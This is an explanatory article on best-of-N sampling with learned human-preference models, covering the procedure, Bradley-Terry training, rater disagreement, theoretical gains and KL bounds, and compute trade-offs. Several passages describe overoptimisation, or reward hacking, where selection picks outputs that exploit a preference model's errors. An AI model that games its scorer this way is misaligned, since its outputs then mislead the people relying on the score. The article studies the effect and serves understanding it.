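# Best-of-N sampling with learned human-preference models: accuracy, overoptimisation and transfer across media

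## Choosing one output from many by predicted preference

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better output from a generative model without training it further. The model, called the generator, produces N outputs for the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the program returns the output with the highest score. The method suits any generator whose output varies between runs, and researchers have applied it to text, images, video and sound. The scorer is often a preference model, which learns from human comparisons or ratings to predict which outputs people will like better. Many papers call it a reward model.

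Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A preference model can therefore pick up aspects of quality that nobody has managed to write down as a rule. But its score is only a prediction, and the practical question is how far to trust the highest of N predictions.

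### The procedure

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a language model as a mapping from prompts to probability distributions over responses. One different token early on can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so N runs produce essentially the same answer and selecting among them has no benefit. Most image and video generators start from random noise instead, and different noise produces a different output.

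Best-of-N then takes three steps:

1. Draw N outputs independently from the generator, all for the same prompt.
2. Run the preference model on each output together with the prompt, which gives one number per output.
3. Return the output with the highest number and discard the rest.

Neither the generator nor the preference model changes during selection. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change the choice. Most of the computation goes into generating the candidates. Sixty-four candidates take about sixty-four times as much computation as one, and each additional candidate raises the expected top score by less than the one before.

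The proxy score is the number the preference model gives an output, and true quality is what that score should predict. For a chat answer, true quality usually means human preference, though *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) also counts passing a proof checker or a suite of software tests. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) notes that true quality is often latent, meaning that it can't be observed when the output is chosen. Experimenters measure it afterwards by asking people or by using a stronger "gold" model in their place.

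Predicted preference can differ from true quality. In an invented example, a chatbot generates four answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The true quality of each answer is the average mark out of ten that a panel of readers would give it.

| Answer | Content | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct but terse | 0.4 | 6 |
| B | Correct, with a helpful comparison | 1.1 | 8 |
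| C | Long, fluent and wrong (the sky reflects the sea) | 1.6 | 4 |
| D | Rambling, mostly about sunsets | −0.7 | 3 |

Best-of-4 returns answer C. The preference model puts four of the six possible pairs in the order the readers would, but both of its mistakes involve C, which has the top score, so they decide the outcome. Taking one of the four answers at random would give an average quality of 5.25. Taking two at random and keeping the higher-scoring one would give 5.67. Using all four gives 4, although the proxy score of the chosen answer is at its highest. When true quality falls as the proxy score rises, researchers call it overoptimisation, or reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated what the item is worth.

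The numbers in the table are rigged to produce a failure. In the first large experiments, selection helped a good deal.

### Early work on summaries and web answers

Much of the early evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained preference models on people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and released almost 65,000 of these comparisons. They focused on training the generator against the preference models' scores, but also tried the simpler method of sampling N summaries at temperature 0.7 and keeping the one with the highest score. They sent some of the selected summaries back to the labellers for further comparisons, and in a separate test they raised N to as much as 2,048.

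A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used the same procedure to produce the main result of *WebGPT*. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting its sources. They then trained a preference model on about 16,000 comparisons and used it to choose among 4, 16 or 64 answers. People preferred the answer chosen from 64 by the largest model to a single answer from that model 68% of the time. They also preferred it 56% of the time to answers written by the human demonstrators whom the model had learned to imitate. The second figure is more telling, because imitation alone should not be expected to exceed 50%.

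Stiennon and colleagues named speech synthesis and music generation as possible uses of this method. Researchers later applied it to images and video, once they had collected human ratings of generated pictures and clips.

### Voting, checking and training

Several other methods also draw many samples or use a preference model, and the literature uses the names inconsistently. WebGPT called best-of-N "rejection sampling", a term many authors now use only for a way of preparing training data. *StarOR* (2026), a paper on turning word problems into optimisation programs, uses "best-of-N" for a voting method that runs N candidate programs and takes the result on which they agree.

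Majority voting needs no scorer. If four attempts at a sum give 17, 17, 19 and 23, the vote returns 17. In *StarOR*, accuracy with voting rose from about 12% with two candidates to about 25% with thirty-two, while the text generated per problem grew more than sixteenfold. But voting requires attempts that can produce the same answer, and two essays or two pictures are almost never identical. It also cannot select a correct answer that only one attempt reached, whereas a good scorer can.

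Checking means running something that settles whether an output is right, such as a test suite or a proof checker. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites the finding that the share of problems solved by at least one sample grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, in several fields where answers are checkable. The survey adds that a correct answer among the samples is of no use unless something selects it. A sound and complete checker removes that difficulty, because it accepts the correct answer whenever one turns up. A preference model offers no such guarantee, and a correct answer can lose to a more attractive wrong one. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues observe that checkable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality and do not directly encode helpfulness, tone or style. For a summary or a picture there may be nothing to run. (The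 word "verifier" straddles the two cases: in work on text it often means a model that estimates correctness, and in work on images it can mean any scorer.)

The same preference model can also be used to train the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces outputs, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. After training, one sample per prompt is enough. The extra computation happens during training, which Stiennon and colleagues put at about 320 GPU-days (the work of 320 graphics processors for a day) for the larger of their two model sizes. Best-of-N doesn't need this training, but it has to generate and score N candidates for every prompt. It can also only choose from what the generator already produces, so it can't return a good output if none of the N candidates is good.

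To compare the two approaches, researchers measure how far each moves the distribution of outputs from that of the original generator, usually with KL divergence. This is the average, over the outputs a procedure returns, of the natural logarithm of a probability ratio. The ratio is the output's probability under that procedure divided by its probability under the original generator. A KL divergence of zero means that the distribution is unchanged. A divergence of one nat, the unit for natural logarithms, means that the returned outputs are about 2.7 times as probable as they were under the original generator, on a geometric average.

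Measured by KL divergence, best-of-N changes the generator's output distribution relatively little. Stiennon and colleagues calculated a divergence of 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.2 nats for N = 512, compared with 18 and 14 nats for their two final reinforcement learning models. These figures are not directly comparable because the models did not all reach the same score. When the team compared the two methods at equal average proxy scores, labellers judged the summaries to be of similar quality, but the trained models had still moved farther from the starting point. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty on KL divergence, which discourages the generator from drifting towards outputs that exploit faults in the preference model. Best-of-N has no penalty term, so the choice of N limits this drift instead.

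In WebGPT, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single-answer baseline 68% of the time, and preferred answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning to the same baseline 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little over selection alone. Nakano and colleagues offer two possible explanations for selection's advantage. Selection used 64 attempts per question, each free to visit different web pages, and the preference model had learned mostly from outputs of the kind that selection produces, which may have made its errors harder for selection to exploit. They also found that careful tuning of the baseline closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and reinforcement learning. The result supports selection where computation per answer is plentiful, but provides little evidence about which method is better with equal computation.

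### Present uses

Laboratories publish little about how their products choose between candidate answers. One of the more specific accounts is Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), a February post about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With computation equivalent to 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them, Claude reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and it kept improving after the gains from majority voting had stopped. The feature was not part of the product at that time. GPQA questions have right answers, so a scorer for them has to predict correctness, and the post does not describe it as a model of human preference. Lambert (2025) writes about more recent practice in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in November 2026. He reports that techniques related to best-of-N are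 often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which spend extra computation on each query.

The use of best-of-N to prepare training data is better documented. Huang and colleagues describe best-of-N as widely used throughout the later training stages of frontier models. In the version Lambert calls rejection sampling, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 or more answers to each of many prompts, commonly at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, then fine-tune the generator on the highest-scoring ones. They can keep the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. These rules pick the same top answer for a single prompt but can give different results across several. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four answers to each, the first rule keeps one answer per prompt. The second keeps the five best answers overall, which include two from one prompt and none from another whose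 answers all scored modestly.

Selection is also used to make training data for preference models. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the most common method is to sample several responses from one model and have a person, a preference model or a judge model (a general language model prompted to compare or grade outputs) pick the better and the worse. When a model picks them, its errors can pass into the data used to train the next preference model.

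Finally, best-of-N can be used to test the scorer. Stiennon and colleagues reasoned that people should still like the outputs a good measure of quality picks from a large number of candidates. They applied this test to ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts word overlap with a reference summary. As N grew, human approval of the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than approval of those chosen by the preference models. Researchers still compare scorers this way. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) had several scoring models choose among the same generator's 16 answers to each problem in a set involving images. The best scorer reached an average accuracy of 53.05%, 0.70 points ahead of the runner-up. These scorers grade the correctness of reasoning steps, so the result is not direct evidence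 about human preference. The small margin also shows that changing the scorer can make little difference to the final answers when the generator and N stay fixed.

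## How human ratings become a score

Preference models are usually trained on comparisons rather than scores. In the most common format, each record holds a prompt, the output a rater preferred and the output the rater rejected. Training on many thousands of these records produces a model that assigns a numerical score to any single output.

### The raters' task

Raters can choose between two outputs, rank several, or grade each one separately. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a chatbot. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and marked how strongly they preferred it. The team discarded choices with the weakest preference, so the data contain no ties, and weighted the rest equally.

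Ranking several answers yields more comparisons per prompt than choosing between two. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to rank four to nine answers at a time, which gave between six and thirty-six pairs per ranking. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the preference model overfitted after a single pass. They therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt together. Before ranking the answers, labellers graded each one from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice.

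Grades can also become preferences. In the HelpSteer2 data set, three to five people grade the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) subtracted one answer's grade from the other's, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

The instructions given to labellers affect what the score means. Ouyang and colleagues defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" in writing, and for borderline cases told labellers to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Labellers put helpfulness first when labelling the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the preference model learned a different order of priorities from the one used to judge the finished system. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers follow their own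 intuitions. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking. The workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most preference models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If output A has score a and output B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

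Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so P = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Before training, the scores are arbitrary. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices more probable by reducing the logistic loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Each choice changes the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the other outcome. A choice of A therefore widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and a choice of B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If raters choose A 73% of the time over many such pairs, these changes cancel out and the gap stays at 1.0.

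Bai and colleagues checked whether score gaps matched people's choices on new comparisons. A model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated, meaning the higher-scoring answer won about as often as the formula predicted. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

The formula is a convenient simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that it "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic". Using a single number forces preferences into a consistent order. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Raters sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle.

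### Why only differences count

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 6.2 and 5.2 give the same 73% as scores of 1.2 and 0.2. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted choice, and that amount can differ between prompts. In statistical terms, as Liu, Shi and Sun note, pairwise data can identify only relative rewards.

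Best-of-N is unaffected because all its candidates answer the same prompt. Comparing scores across prompts is less reliable. A medical answer that scores 2.0 isn't necessarily better of its kind than a poem that scores 0.5. A fixed threshold, such as stopping once a candidate scores above 1.0, could therefore be strict for some prompts and lax for others. Keeping the highest-scoring answers across all prompts, one of the rules Lambert describes for preparing training data, has the same weakness.

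Developers often subtract a constant from every score to set a convenient zero. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written reference summaries to zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with answers written by their labellers. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it can't correct offsets that differ between prompts. A single network scores every prompt, which probably keeps these offsets from being wholly arbitrary, but the comparisons don't determine them. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt avoids the problem.

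Selection needs only the right order, so a scorer doesn't have to estimate probabilities. Sun, Shen and Ton (*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, 2024) propose training for order directly, as a yes-or-no classification task. This approach has outperformed the Bradley-Terry model when the labels are noisy.

### Three designs

Developers take a trained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with a small layer that outputs one number. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the new layer typically receives about 4,000 numbers representing the prompt and answer together, and in the simplest version it computes their weighted sum. Stiennon and colleagues initialised this layer randomly and trained it with the logistic loss.

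Scoring a candidate takes one pass through the network. This usually requires much less computation than writing the candidate, which takes a pass for every token. The scorer can also be smaller than the generator. Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter preference models, partly to save computation and partly because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

This design has no way to represent a tie. Two different answers almost never get exactly the same score, so best-of-N will pick one even if people consider them equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good scorer should place every correct colour above every wrong answer, with a gap larger than the spread among the correct ones. Small differences within that spread don't make any single answer worse, but they can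 reduce variety. If "red" always scores slightly above "green", best-of-N will never pick "green" when both are candidates.

**An image-text similarity model.** To score pictures, developers can start from CLIP, which has one encoder for text and another for images. Each encoder produces a list of numbers, and the similarity of the two lists indicates how well the picture fits the text. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) tuned CLIP on 25,205 choices that users had made on a public chat server. For each choice, a user typed a prompt, received up to four pictures and picked one to refine. Training made the chosen picture's list more similar to the prompt's list and the other pictures' lists less similar.

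The score is 100 times the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Wu and colleagues turn the scores of several pictures into probabilities with a formula that reduces to Bradley-Terry for two pictures. Cosines of 0.21 and 0.20 therefore give the same 73% probability as the earlier example. Each candidate needs one pass through the image encoder, but the prompt is encoded only once. As with the scalar design, exact ties hardly ever occur, and the training data had no option for "equally good".

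Some judge models write about an answer before judging it. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of this design with a plain scalar model. The first version writes a critique of an answer, and a scalar layer then scores the critique. The second reads two answers, writes out its reasoning and ends with "1" or "2". People can inspect the written reasoning, but a poor critique can lead to a poor score. With comparable training data, the second version was more accurate overall than the scalar model, mainly because of large leads on coding and safety. The team still chose the scalar model for further work because it was simpler and needed less computation to run.

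A judge must generate text, perhaps hundreds of tokens, for every verdict. If it compares answers in pairs, finding a winner among 64 candidates takes 63 verdicts in a knockout tournament, or 2,016 if every candidate is compared with every other. Its verdicts can also form a cycle, in which case the winner of a knockout depends on how the candidates are paired. Grading each answer separately takes only 64 verdicts, but whole-number grades produce many ties. On a ten-point scale, at least seven of the 64 candidates must share a grade. A prompt can also let the judge call two answers equal, which represents real ties more accurately, but best-of-N then needs a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing at random among the top answers.

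### Disagreement and noise

All three designs use ratings from people who often disagree. The table gives agreement rates for text, including those from *Safe RLHF* (2023), which compared one overall judgement with separate judgements of helpfulness and safety.

| Source | What raters judged | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | Labellers with researchers | 77% |
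| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of news articles | Labellers with each other | 66.9% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to instructions | Labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to instructions | A separate group of labellers | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Chatbot replies | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
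| *Safe RLHF* | Overall preference | Crowdworkers with each other | 61.65% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness only | Crowdworkers with each other | 69.00% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Safety only | Crowdworkers with each other | 66.53% |

Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs, so these figures show less agreement than they seem to. As a rough guide, suppose every pair has a better answer and each rater independently picks it equally often. Agreement of 73% would then mean that each rater picks the better answer about 84% of the time.

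Raters disagree more on finer scales. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of trained raters graded answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer. They gave the same grade 52.2% of the time and differed by one point 30.7% of the time. Asking about separate qualities seems to reduce disagreement, as the *Safe RLHF* figures suggest. *DMoERM* (2024) reports that raters agreed more often on which piece of writing was better overall when they first graded five qualities, such as readability and logic.

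The effect on the score depends on the kind of disagreement. Random slips made at the same rate on every pair shrink the gaps between scores but don't change the order, because any answer that most people would choose still gets most of the votes. More data can make up for this noise. Shared mistakes are worse, because more data only reinforces them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong.

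Raters often disagree without any of them making a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two data sets in which several raters compared each pair of answers, and found that preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then read samples of these disagreements. More than three-quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the sampled disagreements in the first data set and 24% in the second.

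A single score can only average over readers' different tastes. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one. A perfectly trained Bradley-Terry model would score the short answer 0.4 points higher, which correctly represents the split. Best-of-N would still choose the short answer over the long one every time, just as it would if 99% of readers preferred it.

Trained models often fail to represent disagreement between raters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter preference model from Skywork, a Chinese AI company. The average win probability it gave to the answer it scored higher was 84% on pairs where raters agreed on a winner, and still 76% on pairs that most raters had called a tie. They propose predicting a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of one number. This made it easier to tell divided pairs from agreed ones, although best-of-N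 would still need a rule for using that information.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 gathers its data

Data collection has moved far beyond asking a labeller to compare two summaries. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight open preference models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all with scalar outputs and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The team gathered 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million for training. Over 99% of the 40 million pairs contain text that language models wrote.

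People took part only in the first stage, which ran for eight rounds:

1. Language models described each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain.
2. Annotators used these descriptions to label a small "gold" set. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves.
3. The team trained a preference model on labels from language models and tested it on the gold set.
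4. Wherever it was wrong or unsure, the team looked for similar unlabelled pairs. Several language models labelled these by vote, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage was automatic and used two preference models, the best one from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified labels. The program kept a pair if its original label agreed with the model trained on human-verified labels and with either the other preference model or the language models. Many discarded pairs seemed to be labelled backwards. When the team checked a sample of the labels it had reversed, people agreed with 92% of the reversals.

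Fewer than twenty annotators worked on the project over about nine months. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week implies a total of roughly 100,000, a tiny share of the final data. In an early test, however, human filtering raised the preference model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. The benefit of human labelling also depended on the tools. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers produced a gain of 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 for those who followed the full procedure.

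The team also relabelled the gold set in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The original annotators worked from model-written guidelines and could consult language models, so part of the agreement in the last row may come from annotators and models following the same guidance. The row therefore doesn't show that the guided models understand people's tastes better than people do.

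Other comparisons also suggest that agreement with AI labels depends on who does the rating. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), where the options were better, same or worse, trained in-house annotators matched labels from a GPT-4 system 64% of the time, and annotators hired from the general public matched them 44% of the time. An AI judge can still be closer to the average opinion than an individual person is. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), several crowdworkers assessed each of 900 chatbot responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 against the workers' average, while individual workers scored 0.32 against the average of the others.

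Skywork's procedure also narrows the range of preferences that the score represents. Annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those in which they couldn't tell which answer was better. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences. They avoided mixing pairs with opposite preferences because doing so in early experiments tended to produce models that relied on superficial features such as text formatting.

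## What selection gains when the score is right

The gain from best-of-N is easiest to calculate in an ideal case, where the preference model ranks all outputs by true quality. Selection then returns the best of the N candidates, and no real preference model can do better with the same candidates.

### Win rate

Suppose a reader compares the selected output with one fresh sample from the same generator. The comparison involves N + 1 independent draws, and each of them is equally likely to be the best. The fresh sample is therefore the best with probability 1/(N + 1), and the selected output wins the rest of the time:

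win rate = N / (N + 1)

For any generator whose outputs never tie, the best of N samples beats a fresh sample with probability N/(N + 1), which is 80% for N = 4 and 98.5% for N = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that selection can't exceed this rate when ties count as half a win. If a generator has only two possible answers and gives each half the time, the win rate can't pass 75%, because half of the fresh samples will match the better answer.

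Real win rates are much lower, such as WebGPT's 68% with 64 answers. Errors in the preference model and disagreement among readers probably each explain part of the shortfall. The formula also holds for an inaccurate preference model if that same model judges the comparison. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) point out that a high win rate of this kind doesn't imply high true quality.

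### Expected quality

How much selection improves the output depends on how much quality varies among the generator's outputs, which the win rate doesn't measure. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 4 outputs is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above and the best of 64 is 2.34 above. For a chatbot whose answers to a question average 5 marks with a standard deviation of 1, the expected marks are about 6.0, 6.8 and 7.3. Selection gains little when a generator's outputs are all nearly equal in quality.

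Each doubling of N adds less than the one before. Going from 2 candidates to 4 adds 0.47 standard deviations, and going from 16 to 32 adds 0.30. The best of N outputs usually lies near the level that only one output in N exceeds. In a normal distribution, the share of outputs more than x standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). Setting this share equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 log N), where log is the natural logarithm, so the gain grows roughly as the square root of log N.

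This expression gives the right rate of growth but overestimates the gain. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) calculated an exact value of 2.25 for N = 50, where the approximation gives 2.80. For N = 500, the exact value is 3.04 and the approximation gives 3.53. They recommend dropping the approximation unless N is "fantastically large".

### Distance from the original generator

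To calculate the KL divergence that selection produces, give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the generator's outputs that are worse. An output at rank u wins if it is among the N candidates and the other N − 1 all rank below it. Selection therefore makes it N·u^(N−1) times as probable as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. For the highest of N random ranks, log u averages −1/N, so the result is

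KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The table gives this value alongside the gains. The last column is the largest average gain any method could achieve at the same KL divergence if quality is normally distributed.

| N | Win rate | Expected gain (standard deviations) | KL formula (nats) | Largest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
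| 64 | 98.5% | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 5.91 | 3.44 |

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is only an upper bound, though researchers had long treated it as exact. The derivation assumes that quality is continuous, so no two candidates are ever the same, but a real generator can produce the same answer twice. If there are only two equally likely answers, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 and rises without limit as N grows.

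A proof in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) helps explain the inequality. It starts with continuous random draws, for which the formula is exact, and maps them to the generator's outputs. When several draws map to the same output, the mapping loses information, which can never increase KL divergence. If each draw maps to a different output, the formula remains exact.

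The formula's error is negligible when every output is very improbable. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the generator's most likely output. For N = 64, the error is therefore below 0.01 nats if no answer has a probability above about one in a million. Long answers to open questions can easily meet this condition, but short factual answers don't. When the team asked Google's Gemma 9B model for the capital of France, the formula's result was already well above the true value at about 20 samples.

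Stiennon and colleagues' figures for best-of-N match this formula, so they are also upper bounds. Published comparisons that rely on the formula may overstate how far selection moved the generator's outputs, which can only make selection look worse than it is.

### How close selection comes to the optimum

Another method could in principle change the output probabilities by the same KL divergence and gain more. Mroueh proves that if the score's tails are no fatter than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL). The last column of the table applies this limit. Best-of-N achieves between 91% and 94% of it for the values of N shown.

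The limit is attainable when scores are normally distributed. The optimal method multiplies each output's probability by an exponential function of its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce this distribution if training worked perfectly. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites proofs that best-of-N approaches the same kind of distribution as N grows, provided the scores are bounded. But Mroueh notes that most preference models produce unbounded scores.

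Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compared best-of-N's win rate with the highest possible for a given KL divergence. The optimal method multiplies each output's probability by an exponential function of its rank, whereas best-of-N multiplies it by u^(N−1), where u is the rank scaled from 0 to 1. The gap in win rate is largest at N = 2, where best-of-N achieves 66.7% and the optimal method about 67.6%, and it shrinks as N grows.

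The result assumes that scores are continuous, with a different score for every output, and that they agree with true quality. The first assumption may not matter much, because Beirami and colleagues worked through a generator with only three possible outputs and found best-of-N close to the optimum.

Choosing win rate as the goal matters more, because win rate counts a narrow win the same as a large one. Gui and colleagues defend the choice because pairwise preferences show only the order of outputs, but they accept that it is wrong where scores have an absolute scale. The choice also affects conclusions about imperfect scores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate when the preference model misorders few pairs. Huang and colleagues had earlier found it suboptimal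 for average true quality.

Finally, KL divergence is an imperfect measure of unwanted change. Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect.

### Selection or training

The near-optimality of best-of-N at a given KL divergence doesn't account for compute. Selection generates extra samples for every prompt, while training happens once, so the choice depends on how many prompts the system will answer. If training takes as much compute as generating 10 million answers, it uses less in total than best-of-64 after about 159,000 prompts, because the trained model generates 63 fewer answers per prompt. Selection uses less compute when there are few prompts or the scorer changes often.

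Gui and colleagues tried to avoid generating eight answers for every prompt by training a generator to imitate best-of-8. They used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated an existing preference model's rankings as the truth, so the score was right by definition. Training only on the best of eight answers helped marginally. Adding a second objective, which contrasted the best answer with the worst, worked much better. One of the resulting models won about 85% of comparisons with a single sample per prompt, compared with a theoretical 89% for best-of-8 itself. Other methods that trained directly on preference pairs could reach similar win rates, but they nearly doubled the average length of the answers.

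Training also requires access to the generator's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Many companies offer their strongest models only through an online interface, where customers can request samples but can't freely retrain the model. Jain and colleagues note that best-of-N works with any such frozen model. A customer can change the preference model or N from one request to the next.

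The main limitation of selection is that, even with a perfect scorer, it can't make any output more than N times as probable as it was. If a generator solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 64 candidates is correct is 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, that chance is 0.06%, and raising it to 50% would take about 69,000 candidates.

Training can go further than best-of-N because small improvements can accumulate in the weights, while best-of-N starts again from the same generator each time. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so training rarely creates an ability from a probability of exactly zero. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that training can make extremely unlikely behaviour accessible in practice and reusable across prompts.

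### The cost of sampling and adaptive N

At 500 tokens per answer, best-of-64 sampling generates 32,000 tokens to return 500. Generating the candidates in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. The batch still isn't complete until its longest answer is finished, and a larger batch is more likely to include a very long one. On a busy server, some candidates must also wait for others to finish.

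Best-of-N draws all N candidates even if an early one is already excellent. An alternative is to keep drawing until a candidate passes a quality threshold. Beirami and colleagues compared the two methods. With a threshold that admits the top 1/64 of outputs, the alternative takes 64 draws on average and achieves a win rate of 99.2%, against 98.5% for best-of-64. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is also higher, at 4.16 nats against at most 3.17. Stopping at a threshold therefore gives higher quality for the same average computation, while best-of-N gives higher quality for the same KL divergence.

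In practice, nobody knows in advance which score marks the top 1/64 for a new prompt, and drawing candidates one at a time is slow. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, from November 2026, proposes a compromise with at most two batches. After the first batch, the program estimates the rank u of the best answer so far. The expected improvement in rank from M more candidates is

M/(M + 1) − u + u^(M+1)/(M + 1)

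Four more candidates would add about 0.066 if the best so far has rank 0.80, but less than 0.001 if it has rank 0.98. The program draws a second batch only if the expected improvement outweighs the predicted computation and waiting time. It uses the first batch's response time to predict the second's, so it is more likely to stop when the server is slow. It estimates the best candidate's rank, u, by combining the first batch's scores with a model trained on other prompts, because the scores have no common scale.

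The researchers tested the method on stored scores from 24 combinations of language model, preference model and prompt set, with simulated response times. With no penalty for waiting, the method matched the average rank of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer answers. Knowing the true rank of the best answer would have raised the saving to 25.0%, so estimation error removed much of the possible benefit. Drawing one answer at a time with a perfectly chosen threshold would have saved 48.75%.

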